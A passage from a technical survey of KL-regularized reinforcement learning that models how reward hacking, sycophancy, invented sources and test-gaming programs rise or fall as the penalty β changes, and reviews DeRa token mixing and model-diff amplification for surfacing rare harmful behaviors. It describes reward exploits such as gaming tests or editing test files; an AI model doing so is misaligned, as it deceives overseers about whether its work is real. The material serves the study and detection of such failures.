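In a simple example, a prompt has three kinds of answer. Ordinary answers have a reference probability of 0.9 and a proxy reward of 0. Helpful answers have a reference probability of 0.099 and a proxy reward of 2. Exploiting answers, which are reward hacking, have a reference probability of 0.001 and a proxy reward of 3. The gold rewards are 0, 2 and −1 respectively, so the proxy is correct for the first two kinds but overrates exploiting answers by 4.

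| t | β | Ordinary | Helpful | Exploiting | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 54.5% | 44.3% | 1.2% | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 13.4% | 80.6% | 6.0% | 1.79 | 1.55 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.8% | 81.6% | 16.6% | 2.13 | 1.47 | 2.50 |
| 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.05% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 3.92 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.001% | 19.7% | 80.3% | 2.80 | −0.41 | 5.51 |

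The helpful answer gains probability until the model's average proxy reward reaches 2. This happens at β = 0.40, where e^(3t) = 1,800 and the helpful answer has 84% of the probability. At lower β, its reward is below the average, so its probability falls even though its reward has not changed.

To find where one answer overtakes another, divide one probability by the other, which cancels Z_t:

$$\frac{\pi_t(a)}{\pi_t(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\; e^{t\,(r(a) - r(b))} .$$

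Two answers are equally likely when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their reference log-probabilities. For the exploiting and helpful answers, this is 1/ln 99, or 0.22. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the same rule on a small simulated problem. Two clusters of good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95, so the more likely cluster should have switched at β = 0.132. In the simulation, it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

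As β falls, average gold reward peaks at 1.59 when β is about 0.43, slightly before the probability of a helpful answer peaks. Between β = 0.43 and 0.40, helpful answers gain 0.4 percentage points but exploiting answers gain 1.6, so average gold reward falls. Below β = 0.20, the tuned model has a lower gold reward than the reference policy. The proxy reward rises throughout, so this is a simple case of overoptimization.

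The exploit becomes steadily more common from the start as β falls. Its frequency reaches 1% at β = 1.10. At β = 1, it is already 12 times as common as in the reference policy, at a KL of only 0.42 nats, and its frequency reaches 5% at β = 0.54. A developer who could see the gold reward and chose the β with the highest average, 0.43, would still have a model that exploits the reward 9% of the time.

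### Behaviors that earn mixed rewards

A real behavior B usually covers many responses with different rewards, which makes its curve harder to predict. As β falls, the highest-scoring responses in B take up more of its probability, so E_t[r | B] rises along with the model's average reward and can overtake it.

Sycophancy, in the sense of agreeing with a user's false belief, is a case where this matters. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, express the total change in a behavior since the reference policy as

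$$\mathbb{E}_t[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[f] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(f,\, e^{t r})}{Z_t} .$$

Under a strong KL penalty, whether agreement with the user rises or falls depends only on whether agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under a weak penalty, the highest rewards matter more than the averages. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses agree with the user and half correct them. All corrections earn 1, while 99% of the agreeing responses earn 0 and the other 1% earn 5. As β decreases, the rate of agreement falls from 50% to about 39% near β = 1.6, then returns to 50% by β = 0.96 and reaches 97% at β = 0.5. A developer who tested only models with β above 1.5 would conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

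Shapira and colleagues also measured the initial direction with real reward models. For each question with a false belief attached, they generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. With best-of-n sampling, sycophancy rose with n on those prompts and fell on the others. This supports the predicted direction, but best-of-n applies pressure differently from lowering β, so it does not test the path directly.

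A behavior can even enter, exit and enter again. Take a prompt with four kinds of response:

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Makes unsupported claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90% | 0 | No |
| Careless answer | 9% | 1 | Yes |
| Answer with real sources | 0.999% | 3 | No |
| Answer with invented sources | 0.001% | 4 | Yes |

As β falls, the rate of unsupported claims rises from 9% to 19% near β = 0.79, as careless answers replace refusals, then drops below 4% near β = 0.31, as sourced answers replace the careless ones. It then climbs towards 100% as answers with invented sources become dominant. With the level set at 10%, the rate rises above it at β = 8.2 (an entry point), falls below it at 0.46 (an exit point), and rises above it again at 0.21 (a second entry point). To an evaluator who stopped the sweep at β = 0.3, relaxing the penalty would appear to have solved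 the problem.

This example conflicts with a published theorem. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state that the average of any bounded true reward either moves in one direction along such a path or has exactly one turning point. When the average rises and then falls, they call that point the *hacking threshold*. But if we give a true reward of 1 to responses without unsupported claims and 0 to the rest, the average in this example has two turning points. The theorem's conclusion does hold if the average true reward of responses with a given proxy reward changes direction at most once as the proxy reward rises. The three-answer example satisfies this condition, which is why its gold reward has one peak, but an evaluator can't assume that a particular behavior satisfies it.

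### How sharp an entry point is

A rare behavior with a high reward can seem to come from nowhere as β falls. To see how abrupt this can be, suppose there are only two groups of responses. The behavior has reference probability q, and its reward exceeds that of everything else by a constant gap Δ. The log-odds of the behavior are then

$$\log\frac{p_B}{1 - p_B} = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \Delta\, t ,$$

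which is a straight line in t. The rate reaches 50% at the threshold t* = log((1−q)/q)/Δ. Going from 10% to 90% changes the log-odds by 2 log 9, or 4.39, which takes an increase in t of 4.39/Δ. Dividing this range by the threshold gives a measure of sharpness in which the reward gap cancels:

$$\frac{t_{90\%} - t_{10\%}}{t^*} = \frac{4.39}{\log\left((1-q)/q\right)} .$$

Behaviors that are rarer in the reference policy appear more abruptly as β falls. The table gives the values of β for a reward gap of 1.

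| Reference probability q | β at 10% | β at 50% | β at 90% | Range divided by threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | ∞ | 0.455 | 0.228 | 2.0 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.212 | 0.145 | 0.110 | 0.64 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.086 | 0.072 | 0.062 | 0.32 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 0.0150 | 0.0145 | 0.0140 | 0.064 |

One specific response can plausibly have a probability of 10⁻³⁰. A text of 100 tokens, each of which the model picks with probability one half, has about that probability. A behavior that many different responses can show usually has a much larger q than any one of them. But a weak penalty can make even extremely rare responses likely. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that at β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³.

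For q = 10⁻³, β falls by a factor of 1.9 between the 10% and 90% points, so a sweep that halves β at each step will usually include a model in the transition. For q = 10⁻³⁰, β falls by a factor of only 1.07, and the same sweep will almost certainly go straight from a model that never shows the behavior to one that nearly always does.

In the two-group case, the behavior rate rises almost linearly with KL during a sharp transition, because each extra nat raises it by β/Δ and β hardly changes. For q = 10⁻³⁰, the rate reaches 10% at 6.6 nats and 90% at 61.8, out of a maximum of 69.1. For q = 10⁻³, it reaches them at 0.4 and 5.9 nats, out of 6.9. A series of models at evenly spaced KL budgets would therefore show a gradual increase where a series at evenly spaced values of β shows a jump.

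The starting probability also affects how we should compare sweeps of different models. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, applies the same formula to a verifier that gives correct answers a reward of 1 and incorrect answers 0. Reaching 90% correct takes β = 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 if it is right half the time. If it is already right 90% of the time, no tuning is needed. Dymetman concludes that a target rate of correct answers is easier to interpret than a value of β, although setting a target requires estimating the reference policy's rate.

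Averaging over prompts makes a transition less sharp, because q and Δ differ between prompts. Suppose the gap Δ is 1 on every prompt, but q is 10⁻³ on half of them and 10⁻⁶ on the other half. The overall rate then rises in two steps, with a plateau near 50% between them, and β must fall by a factor of 2.8 for the rate to go from 10% to 90%. A smooth curve for a whole set of prompts may therefore hide abrupt changes on individual prompts.

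### Responses with equal rewards

When two responses have the same reward, the exponential in the ratio formula equals 1 at every t, so the odds between them at every β are the same as in the reference policy. Among all responses with a given reward, the relative proportions therefore never change. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) calls this "level-set invariance".

This matters for reward hacking in coding tasks, where a program that games the tests may earn the same reward as one that solves the problem. Suppose 79% of the reference policy's programs fail the tests, 20% pass honestly and 1% pass by gaming them. As β falls, both kinds of passing program become more common, but the ratio of honest programs to gaming ones stays at 20 to 1. The rate of gaming therefore rises from 1% towards a ceiling of 1/21, or 4.8%. An evaluator using a level of 3% would find an entry point at β = 0.54, while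 one using a level of 5% would find none at any strength.

This path ends at the reference policy restricted to passing programs, which Dymetman calls the *filtered model*. With no penalty, every mixture of passing programs would be equally good, including one that always games the tests, but any penalty, however small, selects a single mixture. For rewards with more than two values, the path ends at the reference policy restricted to the highest-scoring responses, so every behavior that never earns the top reward eventually disappears, including the helpful answer in the three-answer example.

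Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use the invariance as a baseline for studying verifiers that accept some wrong answers. They warn that it holds for each prompt separately and can appear to fail in pooled figures. Suppose that 80% of the reference policy's answers to an easy prompt pass and one in eight of those is an exploit, while 10% of its answers to a hard prompt pass and half of those are exploits. Exploits make up 17% of all passing answers at first. As β approaches 0, nearly all answers to both prompts pass, so the two prompts count equally and the pooled share rises to 31%, even though neither prompt's own share has changed. In the multiplication task that Li and colleagues studied, this effect alone raised the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points. Their trained networks also departed from the invariance itself, because prompts share parameters.

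The invariance works against good responses as well as bad ones. In *GARDO*, a study of image generators, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) note that a good image that is very rare under the reference policy stays rare compared with equally rewarded common ones, so they periodically update the reference. Changing β cannot correct a reward that gives the same score to an honest solution and an exploit, or to a rare good answer and a common one.

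### When "phase transition" is a fair term

The formula for the ideal path is also the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, with negative reward as energy and β as temperature, so lowering β resembles cooling a material. But with a finite set of responses, the sudden appearance of a behavior on the ideal path is not a phase transition in the physics sense, which is a point where some property of the system stops being a smooth function of temperature. Z_t is a finite sum of exponentials and is always positive, so every behavior rate on the path is smooth at every β above 0.

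Physicists face the same difficulty with any finite amount of matter, so they define phase transitions in the limit of an infinitely large system. The corresponding limit here is for a behavior's reference probability to shrink towards zero, for instance because the behavior requires an ever longer specific text. The behavior rate, plotted against t divided by its threshold, then approaches a step. "Phase transition" seems fair for a family of problems that approaches this limit, and loosely for a single case such as q = 10⁻³⁰. It is misleading for q = 10⁻³, where the change extends over a factor of two in β, and for the exploit in the three-answer example.

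A true discontinuity can also occur at β = 0. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with a verifier that makes mistakes. Without a KL penalty, the share of bad answers goes to 0 if the verifier is better than chance and to 1 if it is worse, with an abrupt change between the two. With any positive KL weight, the share instead settles at a stable intermediate value that varies smoothly, although it can be very close to 1 when the weight is small.

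*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) uses the term more freely. It argues that alignment research should borrow the vocabulary of phase transitions, and compares post-training to crystallization. In its main example, random number generation, the model collapses onto a few options during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning mostly redistributes probability among them. The comparison therefore concerns successive stages of training and offers little evidence about what happens as β varies.

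Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, studies β in a sweep of DPO runs and sets out three criteria for the term: a qualitative change over a narrow range of β, results near the boundary that depend on the random seed, and *hysteresis*, meaning that the final model depends on the values of β used earlier in training. In one test, a model trained at β = 0.01 did better on logic questions than one trained at 0.02 and then at 0.01. The ideal path can meet only the first criterion, because each β has one optimum, which doesn't depend on the seed or on earlier values of β. Seed-dependence and hysteresis must therefore come from the training process.

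## Approximating other strengths from one trained model

Training a separate model at every KL strength takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues avoid this with *decoding-time realignment* (DeRa), which approximates a different β while generating text, without further training. DeRa relies on the fact that the reference policy and one optimum determine the rest of the ideal path.

### The identity behind DeRa

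On the ideal path, the ratio of a response's probability at inverse strength t to its reference probability is e^(t·r)/Z_t. The reward r appears only in the exponent, so raising the ratio to a power w has the same effect as multiplying t by w. The factor Z_t^w is the same for every response to a prompt and disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. This gives

$$\pi_{wt}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left[\frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]^{w} = \;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-w}\;\pi_t(y \mid x)^{w} .$$

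Since t = 1/β, the new model is the optimum at β/w. Setting w = 0 gives the reference policy, and w = 1 gives the trained model. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate to stronger penalties, and values above 1 extrapolate to weaker ones. The identity does not contain the reward, so it also applies to models trained with DPO.

In the three-answer example, the odds of an exploiting answer against a helpful one are 1/99 in the reference policy and 0.075 in the ideal model at β = 0.5. With w = 3, the odds become 0.075³ × 99², or about 4.1. The exploit therefore accounts for about 80% of answers at β = 0.17. A developer could calculate this without training a second model.

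### Mixing two models token by token

A real language model has too many possible responses to rescale their probabilities directly. It generates text one *token* at a time, each a word or part of a word, so DeRa applies the identity to each token instead:

1. Run the reference policy and the tuned model on the prompt and the text generated so far. Each produces a *logit*, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary.
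2. Multiply the tuned model's logits by w and the reference policy's by 1 − w, and add them.
3. Convert the sums to probabilities with the softmax function and draw the next token.
4. Append the token and repeat until the response ends.

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to continue with either of two tokens, and the tuned model picks one of them 80% of the time. The mixture picks that token 67% of the time at w = 0.5 and 94% at w = 2.

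### The 2024 experiments

The simplest test used T5-small, a small language model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned to summarize news articles. Summaries with a length between 40 and 50 earned a reward of 0, and all others earned −1. The researchers trained one model at β = 0.1 and compared its mixtures with models retrained at other strengths. The two had similar rewards and length distributions at each strength. A larger model used as a judge rated the summaries from both worse as the length reward rose, so the mixtures also reproduced the harm from overoptimizing a poor proxy.

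A more realistic test used summaries of Reddit posts and a reward model trained on human comparisons. The researchers trained T5-Large at β = 0.1 and set w to 0.5, 2/3, 1, 2, 5 and 10, which correspond to strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01. They had Google's PaLM 2 compare summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixtures and the retrained models had similar win rates even for w above 1, and in both cases some penalties weaker than 0.1 gave better summaries. When the researchers used DPO instead, results from the mixtures suggested that a stronger penalty would work better.

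The result was less favorable on another measure, which counts how often a model assigns the higher average log-probability per token to the summary people preferred. On this measure, the gap between mixtures and retrained models widened as w rose above 1.

Liu and colleagues used the public reference and DPO versions of the chat model Zephyr-7b and asked how to make a fake credit card. At w = 0, the response listed the steps. At w = 1/6, it disapproved of crime but still offered a general overview, and at w = 1 it strongly advised against the idea. At w = 10, it also refused, but words ran together and the response began to lose coherence.

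They also scored mixtures on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks graded by GPT-4. The score was already close to its peak at w = 0.5, so they retrained Zephyr at the corresponding strength, β = 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23, against 7.37 for the original, but kept much more of the reference policy's mathematical ability. It solved 30% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 13% for the original and 36% for the reference policy.

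The last experiment aimed to reduce *hallucination*, which here means adding content that is not in the source. PaLM 2 had to turn lists of arguments for and against a proposal into prose without adding new arguments. In an example about student debt, the response at w = 0.011 included an invented argument about low-income borrowers, while the response at w = 2 kept to the list. At w = 5, the model copied the arguments word for word and added meaningless fragments.

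Liu and colleagues interpret the copying as reward hacking, which is plausible because a verbatim copy adds nothing and so satisfies the reward. But they report no comparison with a model trained at the matching strength of 0.02. The copying and the fragments may come partly from extrapolation, so the example does not establish an entry point for either.

### Why mixing by token is not exact

The identity holds for whole responses, but the algorithm rescales probabilities at every token. For example, suppose two first tokens, A and B, each have a reference probability of 1/2. The reward is 0 or 2 with equal chance after A, and always 1.5 after B. A developer has trained a model to the optimum at t = 1 and wants the optimum at t = 2, so w = 2.

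The exact policy multiplies each first token's reference probability by the average of e^(2r) over the reference policy's continuations of that token. The trained model contains only the average of e^r, and token mixing squares that average.

| First token | Exact factor, average of e^(2r) | Token-mixing factor, (average of e^r)² | Exact probability | Token-mixing probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
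| A | 27.8 | 17.6 | 58% | 47% |
| B | 20.1 | 20.1 | 42% | 53% |

For B, the factors agree because every continuation earns the same reward. For A, squaring the average gives too small a number. The average of w-th powers is at least the w-th power of the average when w is above 1, and at most that when w is between 0 and 1. Extrapolation therefore gives too little weight to tokens whose continuations vary widely in reward, and interpolation gives them too much. When token mixing interpolates from the optimum at t = 2 back to t = 1, it picks A 54% of the time instead of the exact 48%.

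At w = 10, the exact policy picks A 99% of the time, but token mixing picks it only 34% of the time. This error can also create a false exit point. The response with a reward of 2 scores highest, so it must become steadily more common along the ideal path. Under token mixing, its probability peaks at 46% near w = 2 and then declines.

Token mixing can also miss a real reversal. At any point in a text, the log-odds between two next tokens are linear in w, so they can't change direction as w increases. On the exact path, the probability of A falls from 50% to 47% near t = 0.55 and then rises again. No choice of w could reproduce that curve from a single trained model.

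Research on *sharpening* has since examined the same problem. Sharpening raises a model's probabilities to a power to make its most likely responses even more likely, which is what the identity does when the reference policy is uniform. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that sharpening each token separately does not produce the sharpened distribution over whole responses. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the two agree only if the product of the rescaling constants over all tokens is the same for every response.

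*Sequential Monte Carlo* can correct the error with extra computation. It generates many partial responses in parallel, gives each a weight that compensates for the token-level rescaling, and periodically copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. In the example, giving responses that begin with A 1.58 times the weight of those that begin with B restores the exact 58%. *Power-SMC* (2026) applies such weights to sharpening, and *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the method to combine several models, even when they divide text into tokens differently.

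*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), an older approach, keeps the reference policy frozen and trains a second model to predict the average reward of the continuations from any point in a text. A weight chosen at generation time sets how strongly this prediction counts. But the exact policy depends on the average of e^(t·r), not the average reward. The continuations of A have an average reward of 1 and those of B have 1.5, so using these averages at t = 2 would pick A only 27% of the time.

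### What later comparisons found

The most thorough test against retrained models used diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps. In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) mixed a reference and a tuned model at each step. They trained Stable Diffusion XL at six strengths, from β = 500 to 10,000, and used each trained model to approximate the others. These β values are not comparable with those used for language models. The table gives average results on PickScore, a learned measure of human preference, for approximations from the model trained at β = 2,000.

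| Target β | w | Score of trained model | Score of approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 |
| 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.2313 | 0.2313 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 |
| 500 | 4 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 |

For w up to 1, the approximations are within 0.14% of the trained models, but this is a weak test because the trained models from β = 2,000 to 10,000 differ by only about 0.2%. The extrapolations are more informative. They already show a decline in score at β = 1,000, whereas the score of the trained models holds steady down to 1,000 and has dropped at 500. A developer who relied on the extrapolations would have placed the start of the decline at too high a β.

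Interpolating from a weakly regularized model worked better. Manujith and colleagues started from the model trained at strength 500, whose images showed reward hacking, and recovered much of the detail and style seen in images from the model trained at 2,000. They warn that individual images can still look different even when the average scores match.

Evidence for language models is more mixed. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied token mixing at w = 2 to four DPO-trained models. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares responses with those of a baseline model, the win rate rose from 26% to 36% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46% to 58% for Qwen2.5-7B. For the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell from 16% to 10%. Llama 3.2 3B improved on Arena-Hard but got worse on MT-Bench.

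Higher scores do not show that mixing matches training at half the KL strength. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two can be compared directly because the paper's test of different training settings also includes a model trained at that strength.

| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at β = 0.01 | 25.2% | 45.5% |
| Token mixing with w = 2 | 36.5% | 58.0% |
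| Trained at β = 0.005 | 26.9% | 46.7% |

Halving β in training raised the Arena-Hard win rate by 1.2 percentage points, while the mixture meant to imitate that change raised it by 12.5. One plausible reason is that a fixed-length DPO run stops before reaching the optimum, so halving β changes the trained model less than the ideal one. At a learning rate ten times higher, halving β in training cut the win rate from 31.0% to 9.7%. These results qualify the close agreement that Liu and colleagues found. A mixture may outperform the model it is meant to imitate, but it is then a poor guide to the results of training at each β.

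### Extrapolation as a search for rare behaviors

Other researchers use the same formula to make rare behaviors common enough to observe. In *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on data that included 5% bad medical advice. On one unrelated prompt, the fine-tuned model gave a harmful response 1 in 10,000 times, which rose to 1 in 30 at w = 1.3. Goodfire cautions that the method is for detecting behaviors and would overestimate how common they are. The AI developer Anthropic also includes the method in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* among the investigations of the model's internal workings.

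*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates the actual rates of coding failures that fine-tuning has made rare, such as comparing secret tokens in a way that leaks information through timing. It makes these failures frequent by using negative values of w, which push the model past the reference policy in the direction opposite to fine-tuning. It then estimates the failure rate and its slope from about 1,000 labeled responses at a single w, and extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to the original models.

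The slope can be computed without a second measurement, because it equals the average, over the failing responses, of how quickly each response's log-probability changes with w. The two models' token probabilities determine how quickly it changes. This formula is the token-mixing counterpart of the path equation for p_B. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

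Reichherzer and colleagues found that the log failure rate need not be linear in w, even though the token log-odds are, so the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not always hold. They also found that equal values of w represent different amounts of change in different fine-tuned models. For six fine-tuned versions of the same model, the failure curves lined up much better when plotted against KL divergence than against w.

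### Building the adjustment into one model

Token mixing runs two models for every token, which roughly doubles both generation time and memory. Mixing the networks' weights instead, by adding w times the change from fine-tuning to the reference weights, takes less time and memory. If that change is small, the logits vary almost linearly with it, so mixing weights gives nearly the same result as mixing logits. For larger changes, the results differ. Liu and colleagues found that weight mixing performed worse than logit mixing on Zephyr.

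*Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) sets w above 1 to strengthen alignment without further training. Searching for a good w on a 7-billion-parameter model requires only one 24 GB GPU. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* instead keeps only the dominant direction of the weight change, to isolate behaviors that fine-tuning implanted.

A developer can also train a single model to imitate a mixture. Zhu and colleagues mixed a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a version of it that other researchers had tuned using 3,800 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Each new value of w took only 200 training steps. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and the average reduction in response length over three mathematics tests.

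| w | AIME accuracy | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 30.0% | – |
| 0.5 | 38.3% | 17% |
| 1 (tuned model) | 37.5% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 41.3% | 37% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 42% |
| 5 | 31.3% | 48% |
| 10 | 29.6% | 51% |

Responses became steadily shorter as w increased, while accuracy rose and then fell back to about its starting level. The AIME has few problems, so the exact value of w at which accuracy peaked is uncertain.

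In a second method, Zhu and colleagues built an adjustable w into one network. They copied its bottom layer, trained only the copy, and sent each input through both layers. The remaining layers process both outputs, and the network mixes the two resulting sets of logits. This avoids storing a second model but doubles the memory for earlier tokens and slows generation.

A more direct approach would be to train a network that takes β as an input. Each training example would have a randomly drawn β, which would also set its KL penalty. After training, an evaluator could choose any β in the range without slowing generation. Training would include responses sampled under weak penalties, so the network could learn behaviors that occur only under those penalties. But it would use the same parameters at every strength, so what it learned at β = 0.01 could affect its behavior at 0.1. The adjustable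 network of Zhu and colleagues appears to be the closest published design for language models, although its input is w, not β.

| Approach | Training for each new strength | Cost of generation |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A full run | Normal |
| Mixing logits | None | About double the time and memory |
| Mixing logits with sequential Monte Carlo | None | Double, for each parallel response |
| Mixing weights | None | Normal |
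| Training a model to imitate a mixture | A short run | Normal |
| Copied bottom layer | None after one run | Double the memory for earlier tokens, slower |
| β as an input | None after one longer run | Normal |

Manujith and colleagues needed about 336 GPU-hours to train their image model at one strength, so approximating nine more strengths saves about 3,000 GPU-hours. Generation takes little compute by comparison when an evaluator needs only average scores from a few hundred prompts. It takes more when the evaluator wants the rate of a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 responses, which may require hundreds of thousands of responses at each w.

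### What one trained model cannot reveal

Mixing can only extend differences that training has already produced. Any tuned model is optimal for some reward, namely β times the log of its probability ratio to the reference policy. Mixing approximates the path for this implied reward, which matches the proxy reward only as far as the model has learned it. A response that never came up in training may have a very high proxy reward that the tuned model's probabilities don't reflect.

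On the ideal path, a behavior with a reference probability of one in a million and a reward gap of 1 reaches a rate of 50% at β = 0.072. At β = 1, its rate is below three in a million. A training run at β = 1 that samples 100,000 responses has about a three in four chance of never producing the behavior. If the run leaves the behavior's probability unchanged, mixing will predict a rate of about one in a million at every w. A run with a weak penalty might find the behavior and reinforce it.

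Amplifying a small change from early in training can sometimes reveal behavior that appears later. Goodfire tested a 1-billion-parameter model on one harmful request before and after reinforcement learning. The original model refused all 50,000 times, and the finished one complied once in 100 attempts. A checkpoint from 5% of the way through training also refused all 50,000 times, but when its change from the original was amplified with w = 21, it complied once in 25 attempts. However, the experiment extrapolates along one training run and does not test whether a model trained at one β can be used to predict the result of training at another.

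Mixing may produce the right kind of behavior in the wrong form. In one of the coding tasks that Reichherzer and colleagues studied, none of the fine-tuned model's failing programs appeared among the amplified model's failures, so reweighting those failures gave an estimate that was only 1.3% of the true failure rate. Their straight-line estimate was much closer, at 1.3 times the true rate, but an evaluator who read the amplified programs to learn how the fine-tuned model fails would have studied the wrong ones.

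The results also depend on how the developer trained the starting model. Zhu and colleagues graded the second turn of conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. With the copied-layer method, the score fell from 7.5 at w = 0.5 to 5.6 at w = 2. They attribute the drop to training data that contained only single-turn conversations. With token mixing, using a fully fine-tuned model trained on the same preference data, the score rose from 7.8 at w = 1 to 8.3 at w = 2.

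## Why models trained at different strengths depart from the ideal path

Training a separate model at each KL strength avoids the errors of mixing, but the resulting models may still differ from the ideal ones. The ideal path allows any distribution over responses, whereas a real run adjusts the weights of one network for a limited number of steps, using estimated gradients. Each of these differences can change how often a behavior occurs. An entry point in a trained sweep may therefore reflect the training method as well as the reward.

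### How prompts affect one another

The multiplication task of Li and colleagues is small enough to measure such departures exactly. Each of its 64 prompts asks for the product of two digits from 2 to 9, and the 100 possible answers are the two-digit strings from 00 to 99. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters assigns a probability to each answer. For every prompt, the verifier accepts the correct answer and one wrong answer, called a hack. The researchers varied how many prompts share the same hack, from one to all 64. The verifier's error rate is the same in every case, so counting its errors would not reveal the difference.

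Correct answers and hacks earn the same reward, so on the ideal path the share of hacks among a prompt's rewarded answers never changes. Li and colleagues confirmed this numerically for β from 0.05 to 2. They also ran 400 steps of multiplicative updates directly on the probabilities, which reached the ideal optimum for β = 0.05 and left the share of hacks unchanged.

Training the network gave different results. Before reinforcement learning, hacks made up an average of 12.8% of each prompt's rewarded answers. After 400 steps with no KL penalty, they made up 2.5% when each prompt accepted a different wrong answer and 16.0% when all prompts accepted the same one. True accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second. The 16.0% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%, so on its own it is weak evidence that training amplified the hack.

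The number of accepting prompts matters because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Policy-gradient training compares each answer's reward with the model's average reward on that prompt, which here is the pass rate. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer 57 equally often on every prompt, and half of its answers to each prompt pass. An update then makes 57 more likely on a prompt that accepts it, where it scores 0.5 above average, and less likely on a prompt that rejects it, where it scores 0.5 below. Each update also changes the probability of 57 on the other prompts.

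If 40 prompts accept 57 and 24 reject it, the upward pushes add up to 20 and the downward pushes to 12, so 57 becomes more common. Once the pass rate reaches 90%, an accepted 57 scores only 0.1 above average and a rejected one 0.9 below, so the upward pushes add up to 4 and the downward pushes to 21.6. In this simplified case, a hack becomes more common only while the share of prompts that accept it exceeds the pass rate, so it can spread early in a run and decline later.

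The full formula weights each prompt by how often the model answers it incorrectly and by how strongly an update on one prompt affects another. It predicted the direction of the exact cross-prompt effect in 93% of cases when Li and colleagues averaged over prompts, but in only 70% for individual prompts. The effects it leaves out were about as large as those it includes.

To check whether shared weights were responsible, the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the network. Each time the number of accepting prompts doubled, the change in the hack share rose by 2.1 percentage points with shared weights but by only 0.2 points with separate copies, which is consistent with no effect. The separate copies also departed from the ideal path, however. When all prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the copies' hack share fell by 9 points. One likely reason is that when two answers earn equal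 reward, ordinary policy gradients reinforce the more common one more because the model produces it more often.

The learning rate could also reverse the direction of the change in the hack share. The table gives this change in percentage points for runs that use the Adam optimizer.

| Learning rate | Each prompt accepts a different wrong answer | All prompts accept the same wrong answer | Final verifier reward when all accept the same one |
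|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 | 0.997 |
| 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 | 1.000 |
| 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 | 1.000 |

The models in the last three rows have the same verifier reward, but their hack shares differ by up to 84 points, so a developer who tracked only the reward could not tell them apart.

A KL penalty pulls the network back towards the ideal path, but this isn't always an improvement. When each prompt accepted a different wrong answer, raising β from 0 to 0.3 eliminated the 10-point fall in the hack share, but true accuracy dropped from 98% to 82%. This sweep could also mislead an evaluator looking for exit points, because with the level set at 5%, the hack share has one somewhere below β = 0.3, even though it is constant on the ideal path.

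It is unclear how far these results extend to language models. The network is tiny, and the researchers planted the wrong answers during supervised training. Li and colleagues suggest that an exploit that works on every coding task, such as editing the test file, may spread more easily than errors specific to a single task, but they have not tested this on a language model.

### Different routes to the same optimum

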